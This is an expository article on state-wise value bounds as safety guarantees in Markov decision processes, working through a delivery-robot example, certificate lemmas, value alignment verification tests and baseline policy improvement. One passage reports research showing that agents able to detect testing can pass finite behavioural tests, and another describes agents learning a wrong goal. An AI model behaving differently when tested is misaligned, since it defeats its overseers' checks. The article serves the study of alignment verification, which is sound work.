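# State-by-state value bounds as safety guarantees in Markov decision processes

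## Values, references and what it means to certify a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices in an uncertain environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Researchers use MDPs in reinforcement learning (where a program learns from reward), in medical decision support, and in formal verification, where engineers want proof that a system seldom reaches a bad state. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

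State-wise value bounds are one way to define a safe policy. A policy's value in a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards, and the bound sets a minimum for that value in every state, including those the agent rarely visits. The minimum is set relative to a reference, such as the best return any policy could achieve from the same state. Even a test that never wrongly certifies a policy can reject some policies that meet the bound.

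### A delivery robot

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) gives the standard definition of an MDP, which consists of the states, the actions available in each, the transition probabilities, the rewards, and a discount factor γ. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less and the total stays finite even if the process never ends.

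Take a delivery robot whose battery is either full or low, and which can also end up stranded. Let γ be 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | steady | 25 | full |
| full | rush | 28 | full or low, with probability 1/2 each |
| low | recharge | 0 | full |
| low | press on | 27 | low with probability 7/8, stranded with probability 1/8 |
| stranded | wait | 0 | stranded |

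The value of a policy π in state *s*, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in *s* and follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and everything after it:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. Suppose the robot rushes whenever its battery is full and recharges whenever it is low. Let $x$ be the value of this policy when the battery is full and $y$ its value when the battery is low. The Bellman equation gives $x = 28 + 0.8(x/2 + y/2)$ and $y = 0.8x$, so $x = 100$ and $y = 80$.

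The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from *s*. In principle a different policy might be best from each starting state, which would make $V^*$ an odd yardstick for any single policy. This does not happen. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite as well known the result that one policy maximises the value in all states simultaneously. The optimal value satisfies its own Bellman equation:

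$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action *a* once in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ achieves it. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves both facts. For the robot, the solution is 125 when full and 100 when low, which it achieves by going steadily when full and recharging when low. Rushing once when full and then acting optimally would return 28 + 0.8(62.5 + 50) = 118, less than 125. Pressing on once when low would return 27 + 0.8 × 7/8 × 100 = 97, less than 100.

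The robot has four policies that do not randomise. Their values are below, and all four are worth 0 once the robot is stranded.

| Policy | Value when full | Value when low |
|---|---|---|
| steady, recharge | 125 | 100 |
| steady, press on | 125 | 90 |
| rush, press on | 106.7 | 90 |
| rush, recharge | 100 | 80 |

The last two rows show that a robot that rushes does better in both states if it also presses on, even though pressing on is a mistake for an optimal robot. The gap identity below explains why.

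### Meeting a bound and passing a test

A state-wise bound has the general form

$$V^\pi(s)\ \ge\ W(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where W is a list of floors, one per state, built from the reference. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, who want software to offer doctors several acceptable treatments, consider bounds that measure a policy against the optimum. The simplest of these allows a fixed tolerance ε, so that W(s) = V*(s) − ε. With ε = 20, the robot's floors are 105 when full, 80 when low and −20 when stranded.

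The qualifying set contains every policy that actually meets the bound. It includes three of the robot's four policies and many randomised ones. The policy "rush, recharge" is excluded because its value with a full battery is 100, below the floor of 105 for that state.

With three states, anyone can check whether a policy is in the qualifying set by solving the Bellman equation. For a large system this takes a lot of computation, and a person who receives the answer from somebody else's software may have no good reason to believe it. Such a person wants a quick test that, if passed, proves the policy meets the bound. A test's certified set is the set of policies it can prove meet the bound. A sound test certifies only qualifying policies, so its certified set lies inside the qualifying set and may be much smaller.

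Accepting an action whenever $Q^*(s,a)$ reaches the floor does not guarantee that the resulting policy meets the bound. Rushing passes this test (118 against 105), and so does recharging (100 against 80), but the policy that combines them breaks the bound. Tang and colleagues point out that $Q^*$ is calculated as if the agent acted optimally from the next step onwards, when in fact it will go on following its own policy.

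### The certificate lemma

The repair is to credit the agent, after one step, with the floor and no more. Define the one-step operator of π, which turns any list of numbers W into a new list:

$$(T_\pi W)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big]$$

This is the worth of one step of π followed by a final payment of W at whatever state comes next.

**Certificate lemma.** If $(T_\pi W)(s)\ge W(s)$ in every state, then $V^\pi(s)\ge W(s)$ in every state.

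The proof needs three properties of the operator, all of which *CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every inference. The operator is monotone, meaning that raising entries of W never lowers an entry of $T_\pi W$, because W enters only through averages. It is a contraction, so applying it to two lists multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Finally, $V^\pi$ is the only list it leaves unchanged, which restates the Bellman equation.

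Now suppose $T_\pi W\ge W$ in every state. Apply the operator to both sides. By monotonicity $T_\pi^2 W\ge T_\pi W$, and repeating the step gives

$$W\ \le\ T_\pi W\ \le\ T_\pi^2 W\ \le\ \cdots$$

The contraction property forces this sequence towards $V^\pi$. A sequence that never decreases cannot converge to something below its first member, so $W\le V^\pi$. ∎

The list $T_\pi^k W$ gives the expected return, from each state, of following π for *k* steps and then receiving the value W assigns to the state reached. Suppose that, from every state, following π for one step before receiving W is at least as good as receiving W immediately. Then adding more steps never lowers the expected return. As *k* grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of W to zero, so the expected return from following π forever is also at least W in every state.

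We can test "steady, press on" against the floors 105, 80 and −20. With a full battery, one step gives 25 + 0.8 × 105 = 109, above 105. With a low battery, it gives 27 + 0.8(7/8 × 80 − 1/8 × 20) = 81, just above 80. In the stranded state, it gives −16, above −20. The policy therefore passes, and we did not need to know its value. Applying the operator again raises the entry for the low state from 81 to 82.1, then to 83.2, approaching the true value of 90.

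The lemma does not require the floors to be the value of any policy. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) consider a learner with several imperfect advisers and let W be the value of the best adviser in each state. Even if no single adviser achieves W everywhere, a learner that passes the one-step check against W does at least as well as every adviser from every state. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, prove the corresponding lemma for lists with one entry per pair of state and action.

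More often W is the value of an older policy, and the lemma shows that a new policy improves on it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contains the proof in this form, for a method that trains an agent to imitate its own successes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the check to a new policy that multiplies the old probability of each action by Q/V, where V is the old policy's positive value in the state and Q is its value when it starts with that action. Following the new policy for one step and then the old one is worth the average of Q² under the old policy, divided by V. The average of Q² is at least the square of the average of Q, which is V², so the result is at least V. This holds in every state, so the new policy is no worse than the old one in any state.

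In verification, the word "certificate" has a stricter practical sense. Because verification software can itself contain bugs, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, built a program that outputs, along with its result, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check with one-step inequalities. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to generate a verified checker. The checker works with exact fractions because floating-point rounding errors usually break the inequalities. During development, failed checks led the researchers to real bugs in their own code.

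Their setting also exposes an assumption in the lemma, which is that the proof above requires γ < 1. If γ = 1, the check for the stranded robot, which waits forever for no reward, becomes 0 + W ≥ W. This holds for any W, even 1,000,000. Chatterjee and colleagues face the same problem because they study the undiscounted probability of ever reaching a target. The claim that the target is certain to be reached from every state always satisfies the one-step equation, whether or not it is true. To certify a lower bound on this probability, they therefore also require a ranking function, which assigns each state a bound on its distance to the target. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping the process after a set number of steps and requiring W to be zero at the end.

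### What the check leaves out

The policy "rush, press on" fails the same test. With a full battery, one step gives 28 + 0.8(105/2 + 80/2) = 102, which is below the floor of 105. But the policy's true value there is 106.7, and it also clears the floor in the low state, so it belongs to the qualifying set but not to the certified set.

The check fails in the full state because it uses the low-battery floor of 80, the least that the bound allows, although the policy earns 90 from a low battery. Raising that floor to any number from 87.5 to 90, while keeping 105 for full and setting 0 for stranded, makes the policy pass in every state. The new floors are at least as high as the old ones, so the original bound follows. If the low-battery floor is above 90, the check fails in the low state, because the policy earns only 90 from there.

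The Bellman equation gives $T_\pi V^\pi = V^\pi$, so $V^\pi$ always passes the check for π, with equality. A policy therefore meets the bound W exactly when some list W′, nowhere below W, passes the check for that policy. If W′ can be chosen after seeing the policy, the lemma can certify every policy that meets W. Such a policy can fail the check only when W itself is fixed in advance as the list to test.

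Choosing W′ takes computation of its own. Computing $V^\pi$ exactly means solving the equations that the check was meant to avoid, and in a large system the full list of values is too long to write down. Eshwar and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Their algorithm looks for the list farthest above the previous one, subject to the one-step inequality. If it may use any list, it finds the policy's exact value, given a suitable measure of distance. If it may only use lists that some approximating formula can express, it still finds a true lower bound, though perhaps a loose one.

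### Where the lost value goes

For a bound against the optimum there is an exact account of how a policy falls short. The gap of an action, $g(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, is the value lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative. Rushing has a gap of 125 − 118 = 7, pressing on has a gap of 100 − 97 = 3, and the robot's other actions have none. The total loss is the expected discounted sum of the gaps along the way:

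$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]$$

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. People usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford, although *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) calls their paper only "one of the first references" for it. Kakade and Langford state it for a distribution of starting states. State-wise bounds need the version for a single starting state, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives.

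The proof is a telescoping sum. By the definition of the gap, the reward at step *t* equals $V^*(s_t)-\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})-g(s_t,a_t)$ on average over runs of π. We multiply by γ^t and sum over all steps. The expected discounted rewards add up to $V^\pi(s_0)$, and each $V^*$ term after the first cancels because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Therefore $V^\pi(s_0)$ equals $V^*(s_0)$ minus the expected sum of the discounted gaps.

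In the identity for "rush, recharge", the robot loses 7 each time it acts with a full battery and nothing when it recharges. A visit at step *t* counts as 0.8^t of a visit. If the robot starts in the full state, the expected count of visits to that state is 1/0.28, or about 3.57, so the total loss is 7/0.28 = 25, which is the difference between 125 and 100. If it starts in the low state, it first spends a step recharging at no loss, so the loss of 25 is delayed by one step and discounted to 0.8 × 25 = 20.

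The odd ranking in the table arises because the loss from a bad action depends on where the rest of the policy leads. If the robot continues instead of recharging, it loses 3 per step in the low state, but it never gets back to the full state, where it would lose 7 per step. Starting from a full battery, its discounted visits are 1.67 to the full state and 2.22 to the low state, so the loss is 7 × 1.67 + 3 × 2.22 = 18.3.

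The same telescoping works with any W in place of $V^*$, as Cheng and colleagues show for processes of fixed length, and it gives a second proof of the certificate lemma:

$$V^\pi(s)-W(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big((T_\pi W)(s_t)-W(s_t)\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]$$

The check requires every term on the right to be non-negative, while the bound requires this only of their sum. Under "rush, press on" with the original floors, the terms are −3 when full, +1 when low and +4 when stranded, and the discounted total from a full battery is +1.67. A later surplus offsets the early shortfall, which a test of one state at a time can't detect. With W = V* − ε, the check is equivalent to capping the average gap in each state, here at 4. A later section examines how far such a cap, or any other fixed list of permitted actions, can reproduce the qualifying set.

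### Three references

The choice of W does not follow from the mathematics, and there are three main candidates. The first is the optimal value, so that the policy may lose only a set part of what was achievable from each state. The second is the value of a policy that people already trust, so that the new policy must do no worse, or not much worse, than current practice. The third is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from each state, which makes the guarantee an upper bound on risk instead of a lower bound on value. In the robot example, the risk of stranding can be kept at zero from both full and low. The policy "steady, press on" is at most 10 short of the optimum in value, yet it eventually strands the robot once the battery is low.

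## First view: a safe policy is close to the optimum from every state

A bound measured against the optimal value adjusts to what each state allows. The stranded delivery robot earns nothing whatever it does, so with one fixed bound for all states, every policy would fail if the bound were above 0, and every policy, including "rush, recharge", would pass if it were 0 or below. The bound V* − 20 sets floors of 105, 80 and −20, so a policy fails only if its value from some state is more than 20 below the best achievable there.

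Decision theorists call the shortfall V*(s) − V^π(s) the regret. The largest regret over all states is 0 for "steady, recharge", 10 for "steady, press on", 18.3 for "rush, press on" and 25 for "rush, recharge". The lowest value over all states doesn't distinguish these policies. It is 0 for all four, because no policy can achieve more than 0 from the stranded state. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found the same weakness in training. An agent trained to maximize its worst-case value can learn the wrong goal when some situations allow only a low return.

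Their main results concern situations that are rare in training. For example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of them. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training method that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse, which will do badly in any set of mazes where the cheese is usually somewhere else.

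A limit on the largest regret rules this out. If the mouse's regret is at most ε in each maze, its average regret is at most ε under any mixture of mazes. If we treat every state of an MDP as a possible starting situation, the limit becomes the state-wise bound with W = V* − ε. In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on random mazes produced policies that followed the wrong goal. Training that repeatedly selected high-regret mazes was more robust, although it did not always find a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

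### ε-value alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked how a person could test an agent against this standard. They wanted something like a driving test, with a few questions, prepared once, that work for any agent. In their setting a human has a reward function R, which settles what counts as good, and a robot has a policy π′. The policy is ε-value aligned if

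$$V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi'}_R(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where the subscript means that both values use the human's reward. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. Of the delivery robot's four policies, three are 20-value aligned and only "steady, recharge" is exactly aligned. The definition takes R as correct, and a later section deals with errors in it.

A test can pass a misaligned robot or fail an aligned one. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps both error rates under chosen limits. A test that never passes a misaligned robot is sound in the sense of the previous section.

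To infer the robot's behaviour in every state from a few answers, they assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal for some reward function R′ of its own. This assumption alone excludes no policy, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. But once the tester knows R′, the assumption determines which actions the robot might take, even in states the tester never asked about.

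### Why a shared optimal policy is not enough

Write OPT(R) for the set of all policies that take only optimal actions under R. A rational robot is exactly aligned if

$$\mathrm{OPT}(R')\subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R).$$

The robot may follow any policy in OPT(R′), and the tester does not know which, so the human must be content with all of them. The two rewards need not be equal, because infinitely many reward functions have the same optimal policies.

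The set of all rewards that make the human's optimal policy optimal is too large to accept in full. Ng and Russell described this set in 2000, in work on inferring rewards from behaviour, and Brown and colleagues call it the consistent reward set. The delivery robot example shows the problem. Suppose the robot's reward gives x for going steadily, y for rushing and z for pressing on, and nothing for recharging or waiting. The human's reward gives 25, 28 and 27 for the same three actions.

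Going steadily and recharging when low is worth 5x to the robot from a full battery and 4x from a low one. Rushing once and then returning to that policy is worth y + 0.8(5x/2 + 4x/2) = y + 3.6x. Pressing on once is worth z + 0.8 × 7/8 × 4x = z + 2.8x. The human's optimal policy is therefore optimal for the robot too whenever

$$1.4x\ge y\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.2x\ge z.$$

A robot with x = 10, y = 14 and z = 11 satisfies both conditions, the left one with equality. This robot values rushing and going steadily equally, so it may rush every time, and the human loses 25 under "rush, recharge" from a full battery. The all-zero reward also satisfies both conditions, and it leaves the robot free to do anything.

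### The aligned reward polytope

Replacing ≥ with > fixes this. A robot with x = 10, y = 13 and z = 11 passes the strict test, since 14 > 13 and 12 > 11. Its amounts are very different from the human's, but going steadily and recharging is its only optimal policy.

For the general case, Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of *k* features that human and robot share, so that R(s) = w · φ(s) and R′(s) = w′ · φ(s). For each state *s* and action *a*, let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes *a* once and then follows the human's optimal policy. The test requires

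$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0$$

for every state *s*, every action *a* that is optimal for the human there and every action *b* that is not. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the region that satisfies them all is the aligned reward polytope. The tester computes the inequalities once, discards redundant ones by linear programming, and reuses the rest for every robot. Nobody has to work out the robot's optimal policy.

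Suppose the human has a single best action in each state. The inequalities then mean that departing once from the human's policy always lowers the expected return under the robot's reward, R′. The human's policy therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R′, and because the inequalities are strict, it is the robot's only optimal policy. Conversely, any exactly aligned reward satisfies the inequalities, so the test has no false positives or false negatives.

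Ties are a bigger problem, because the result can fail when the human has more than one best action, and Brown and colleagues do not exclude that case. Suppose that an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room with two doors, both worth nothing to the human. The human's policy, if it ever entered the room, would toss a coin to choose a door. A robot agrees about the 1 but values the right-hand door at 2. With γ = 0.8, entering the room and tossing the coin is worth 0.8 to the robot, which is less than 1, so the robot passes the test. The test puts no condition on the choice of door, because both doors are optimal for the human. But the robot would always choose the right-hand door, which makes the room worth 1.6 to it, so it enters and the human loses 1.

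### What the tester can ask

A tester who cannot see w′ may still be able to check the inequalities. Brown and colleagues give four kinds of question that make this possible.

| What the robot reveals | How the tester uses it | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights w′ | Checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | Solves linear equations for w′ | At most *k* |
| Its optimal values under R′ | Recovers rewards from the Bellman equation, then w′ | At most *k*(*d* + 1), where *d* is the largest number of states that can follow an action |
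| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Turns each answer into an inequality on w′ | For random pairs, a number that grows logarithmically with the accuracy wanted |

Preferences give a guarantee only if the resulting inequalities exclude every reward outside the polytope.

Often the tester can only watch the robot's actions, and no finite number of them can establish exact alignment. Suppose that the robot with a full battery tosses a coin to choose between going steadily and rushing. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that ten observations in that state all show it going steadily. More observations make such a run less likely but never impossible. A tester who could read the action probabilities would only have to check, in each state, that no suboptimal action has a positive probability.

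Allowing a tolerance makes the problem less severe. By the gap identity, a delivery robot that rushes on 1% of its visits to the full state, and otherwise acts optimally, loses at most 0.01 × 7 × 5 = 0.35. A mistake too rare to observe reduces value only slightly unless its gap is very large. The tester still needs repeated observations in many states, and Brown and colleagues consider finding the smallest adequate set computationally intractable. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that when agents can pick up signs of being tested, finite testing identifies only a class of policies that behave alike under test.

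### How the tests performed

For robots that reveal only actions, Brown and colleagues tried three shortcuts. In each, the tester asks what the robot would do in selected states and fails it if any answer is suboptimal for the human. The critical-states method selects states where the best action is better than the average action by more than a threshold. The second method, which they adapted from research on teaching machines by example, uses the states along a few informative trajectories. The third uses only the states that give rise to the non-redundant inequalities of the polytope.

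In a small island grid world, the human's reward was +50 for the goal, −1 for open ground and −50 for water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ground, and the other checked that it preferred crossing ground to entering water. The polytope shortcut also needed only two states, while the other two shortcuts produced many redundant questions.

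The researchers generated 50 random grid worlds for each combination of grid size and number of features. In each world, they drew 50 random reward vectors, computed an optimal policy for each vector and removed duplicates. Asking for weights or for trajectory preferences produced no errors, and the trajectory method was nearly perfect. The polytope shortcut used fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. The critical-states test got longer as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex.

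Accuracy in this experiment was one minus the share of misaligned agents that passed. By design, the shortcuts never fail an agent that is exactly aligned, so the measure is fair for ε = 0. It does not measure how the shortcuts would classify agents that are aligned only within a tolerance. For example, a shortcut that tested the low-battery state would fail "steady, press on", although that policy is never more than 10 below the optimum.

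A driving simulation was the hardest case because its states and actions are continuous, so the tester cannot list them. The researchers built tests from a simulated human's preferences between pairs of trajectories, leaving out pairs whose estimated values differed by less than ε. They collected 10, 25, 50 or 100 preferences at a time, with ten repetitions. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these used only six questions out of 100. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 preferences.

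This perfect score does not quite show that the bound holds, because the researchers did not compute the robot's shortfall in each state. Instead, they counted a robot's reward as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on every suitable question from a longer questionnaire of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that the answers to a few questions can predict the answers to many.

In a pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the authors, the best accuracy was 72%. The authors labelled a reward as aligned if its optimal trajectory looked reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores what the agent would do in states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. A state-wise bound differs from an ordinary performance test because it also applies in those states.

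### One test for many environments

All these tests use a fixed environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that if the tester can build any environments, two are enough to verify ε-value alignment in every MDP with the same states and reward, whatever its actions and transitions.

If two reward functions differ by at most ε(1−γ)/2 in every state, the value of any policy differs by at most ε/2 between them. Under the robot's reward, the robot's policy is at least as good as the human's optimal policy. Switching to the human's reward can raise the value of the human's optimal policy by at most ε/2 and lower the value of the robot's policy by at most ε/2, so the robot's policy is within ε of the human's optimum from every state.

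The tester must therefore find out whether the robot's reward is close enough to the human's. Both rewards are rescaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In each of the other states, the robot can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the human's best state with probability α and otherwise to the human's worst. A rational robot prefers to stay if its reward in that state exceeds the gamble's average reward.

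With γ = 0.8 and ε = 1, the permitted difference is 0.1. In one state, the human reward is 0.6. The gamble there succeeds with probability 0.5 in one environment, where the robot should stay, and 0.7 in the other, where it should gamble. A robot that makes the right choice in both has a reward between 0.5 and 0.7 in that state. If it chooses correctly in every intermediate state of both environments, its reward is within 0.1 of the human's in every state.

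Passing is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose the robot's reward is 0.75 in that state and correct in all others. The robot fails because it prefers staying to accepting the 0.7 gamble, but its error can lower the human's value by at most 0.15/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75, which is within the tolerance.

Although the test uses only two queries, each obtains a complete policy, with an action for every state, so the amount of information grows with the number of states. Earlier work by Amin and Singh, which aimed to learn the robot's reward rather than just check it, needed a number of such queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The permitted difference depends on γ, so a tester who wants one test for several discount factors must build it for the largest.

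### Building a policy with a near-optimal guarantee

The tests above require an existing agent and exact knowledge of how the environment behaves. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask whether one can construct a policy that is near-optimal from every state using only an approximate model of the environment.

Their setting is public policy. Each member of a society has a utility for every possible state of that society, and a welfare function combines these utilities into one number, for instance their average. The reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next state. The value of a policy, which they write $\mathcal{W}^\pi(s)$, is then the expected discounted sum of future welfare. A policy is δ-ε-probably approximately aligned if, for any given state *s*,

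$$\mathcal{W}^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}\mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s)-\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

When δ = 0, this is the bound Brown and colleagues use, with social welfare as the reward. When δ is above 0, the probability applies to each state separately, so in a society with millions of possible states, the definition allows the bound to fail in at least one of them almost every time.

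The existence theorem concerns the quality of the world model, which predicts the probability p̂ of each next state when the true probability is p. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p̂) over outcomes drawn from p. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. They prove that a probably approximately aligned policy exists, even with δ = 0, if in every state and for every action

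$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\ <\ \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta\mathcal{W}^2}.$$

Here Δ𝒲 is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. The policy is also "computable", meaning only that the computation it needs does not depend on the number of states.

The proof constructs the policy by adapting a planning method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2002. Before each decision, the planner uses the model to simulate possible futures to a depth of *H* steps. At each step, for each action, it draws *C* next states to estimate the value of what follows. It draws *K* more states to estimate the immediate reward, and asks *n* members of the society to rate each one. It then works back from the last step to estimate the value of every action available now, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

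More samples and a deeper search reduce every source of error except the model's inaccuracy. Let ΔU be the range of one-step utilities, so that Δ𝒲 = ΔU/(1−γ), and let *d* be the model's largest KL divergence. A wrong prediction can distort the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows by up to √(2d) ΔU/(1−γ). This error can recur at every step of the plan, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ). The agent may overestimate one action and underestimate another, so the loss from each choice can be twice the estimation error. Losses from repeated choices add a final factor of 1/(1−γ). The total is √(8d) ΔU/(1−γ)³, and requiring this to be less than ε gives the condition in the theorem.

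A policy based on random samples can meet the bound with certainty because the bound applies to the policy's expected value, which already includes the effect of unlucky samples. The planner draws new samples before every decision, and an unlucky draw occasionally leads to a bad action. With enough samples, the average loss from these actions is at most ε.

### How accurate the model has to be

Take γ = 0.9 and one-step utilities with a range of 1, so that Δ𝒲 = 10, and let the tolerance ε be 1, a tenth of the whole range. The condition becomes

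$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\ <\ \frac{1^2\times 0.1^4}{8\times 10^2}\ =\ 1.25\times10^{-7}.$$

If an action has two equally likely outcomes, the model's probabilities for them must be accurate to within about 0.00025. Estimating a probability that precisely from experience takes around four million observations, and the theorem requires this accuracy for every action in every state. The limit shrinks with the square of the tolerance, so reducing the tolerance to 0.1, a hundredth of the range, makes the limit a hundred times smaller. Looking further ahead lowers it even more, to 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ when γ = 0.99 and the tolerance is again a tenth of the range.

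With the same figures, two available actions and a perfect model, the formulas for δ = 0 call for a search 66 steps deep with about 10¹¹ simulated successors per action at each step, or more than 10⁷⁰⁰ simulated states for a single decision. If welfare is average utility, the planner would also have to consult all but about 400 people in a society of one million. These amounts are sufficient and perhaps far more than necessary, but they show that a policy can be proven computable without being shown to be practical to compute.

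Berdoz and Wattenhofer largely concede the objection. They accept that their policy needs many samples when ε is small, and they think it unlikely that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions. They argue that a better algorithm might reduce the number of samples but would not solve the problem of building an accurate model. In most realistic settings, existing knowledge determines the model's accuracy, which limits how small a tolerance anyone can guarantee. They therefore turn to a weaker notion of a "safe" policy, which a later section describes.

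Read in that direction, the theorem gives the tolerance a given model can support. In the example, a model whose divergence exceeds 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ supports only tolerances above 10. Every policy meets those, because the entire range of values is 10. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the probability of heads in a coin toss is enough to produce a divergence of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a model's error can be measured exactly only if the true probabilities are known, in which case nobody would need the model. They suggest using a conservative estimate instead. Overestimating the error keeps the guarantee valid but makes the tolerance larger.

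## Second view: a safe policy does no worse than a trusted one

A guarantee relative to the optimum depends on some estimate of what the best policy could earn, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem shows how accurate a model this can require. A hospital or company usually has a reference that is easier to measure, the policy it already follows, which researchers call the baseline. It can measure what the baseline earns from its logs, without knowing the optimum. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, describe a manager who will not deploy an untested policy without some assurance that it performs at least as well as the current one.

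The baseline always meets this bound, so a method that finds nothing better can return it. Having this fallback matters most where mistakes take a long time to show. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may not be clear for several years and a bad update could stay in use until then.

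### The policy improvement theorem

Let π_b be the baseline, and let $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ be the return from taking action *a* once in state *s* and following the baseline afterwards. If we use the baseline's own value as the list of floors, W = V^{π_b}, the certificate lemma becomes the policy improvement theorem:

$$\text{if}\quad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\ \ge\ V^{\pi_b}(s)\ \text{ in every state, then}\quad V^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi_b}(s)\ \text{ in every state.}$$

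The left-hand sum is $(T_\pi V^{\pi_b})(s)$, so the condition is exactly the lemma's one-step check.

The theorem gives a list of permitted actions for each state $s$, namely those with $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\ge V^{\pi_b}(s)$. A policy that uses only the listed actions in a state passes the check there, whatever it does in other states, because the average Q-value of its actions is at least $V^{\pi_b}(s)$. The list is never empty, because $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ is an average of the Q-values of the baseline's actions. The table below gives the lists for the delivery robot, with the Q-value of each permitted action in brackets. In the first row, pressing on once strands the robot with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves it with a low battery, where the baseline's value is 80, so the Q-value is 27 + 0.8 × 7/8 × 80 = 83.

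| Baseline | Value when full, low | Permitted when full | Permitted when low |
|---|---|---|---|
| rush, recharge | 100, 80 | steady (105), rush (100) | recharge (80), press on (83) |
| rush, press on | 106.7, 90 | steady (110.3), rush (106.7) | press on (90) |
| steady, press on | 125, 90 | steady (125) | recharge (100), press on (90) |
| steady, recharge | 125, 100 | steady (125) | recharge (100) |

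The first row shows the main weakness of this reference. "Rush, recharge" is such a poor baseline that every policy meets the bound.

In the second row, the list forbids recharging, although the optimal policy recharges. Recharging once and then returning to this baseline is worth only 85.3, because the robot would go back to rushing. The policy "steady, recharge" therefore meets the bound but fails the check. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) note this possibility in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. The robot can still reach that policy in two rounds. It first adopts "steady, press on", which the list permits. With that policy as the new baseline, the third row applies and the list permits recharging. Repeating these rounds is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, and no round lowers the value of any state.

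The theorem also covers some policies that use actions outside the list, if better actions in the same state make up for them. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one is better than the other. The worse action is not on the list, but a new policy still meets the theorem's condition in that state if it picks the better one at least half the time.

### From every state to the start state

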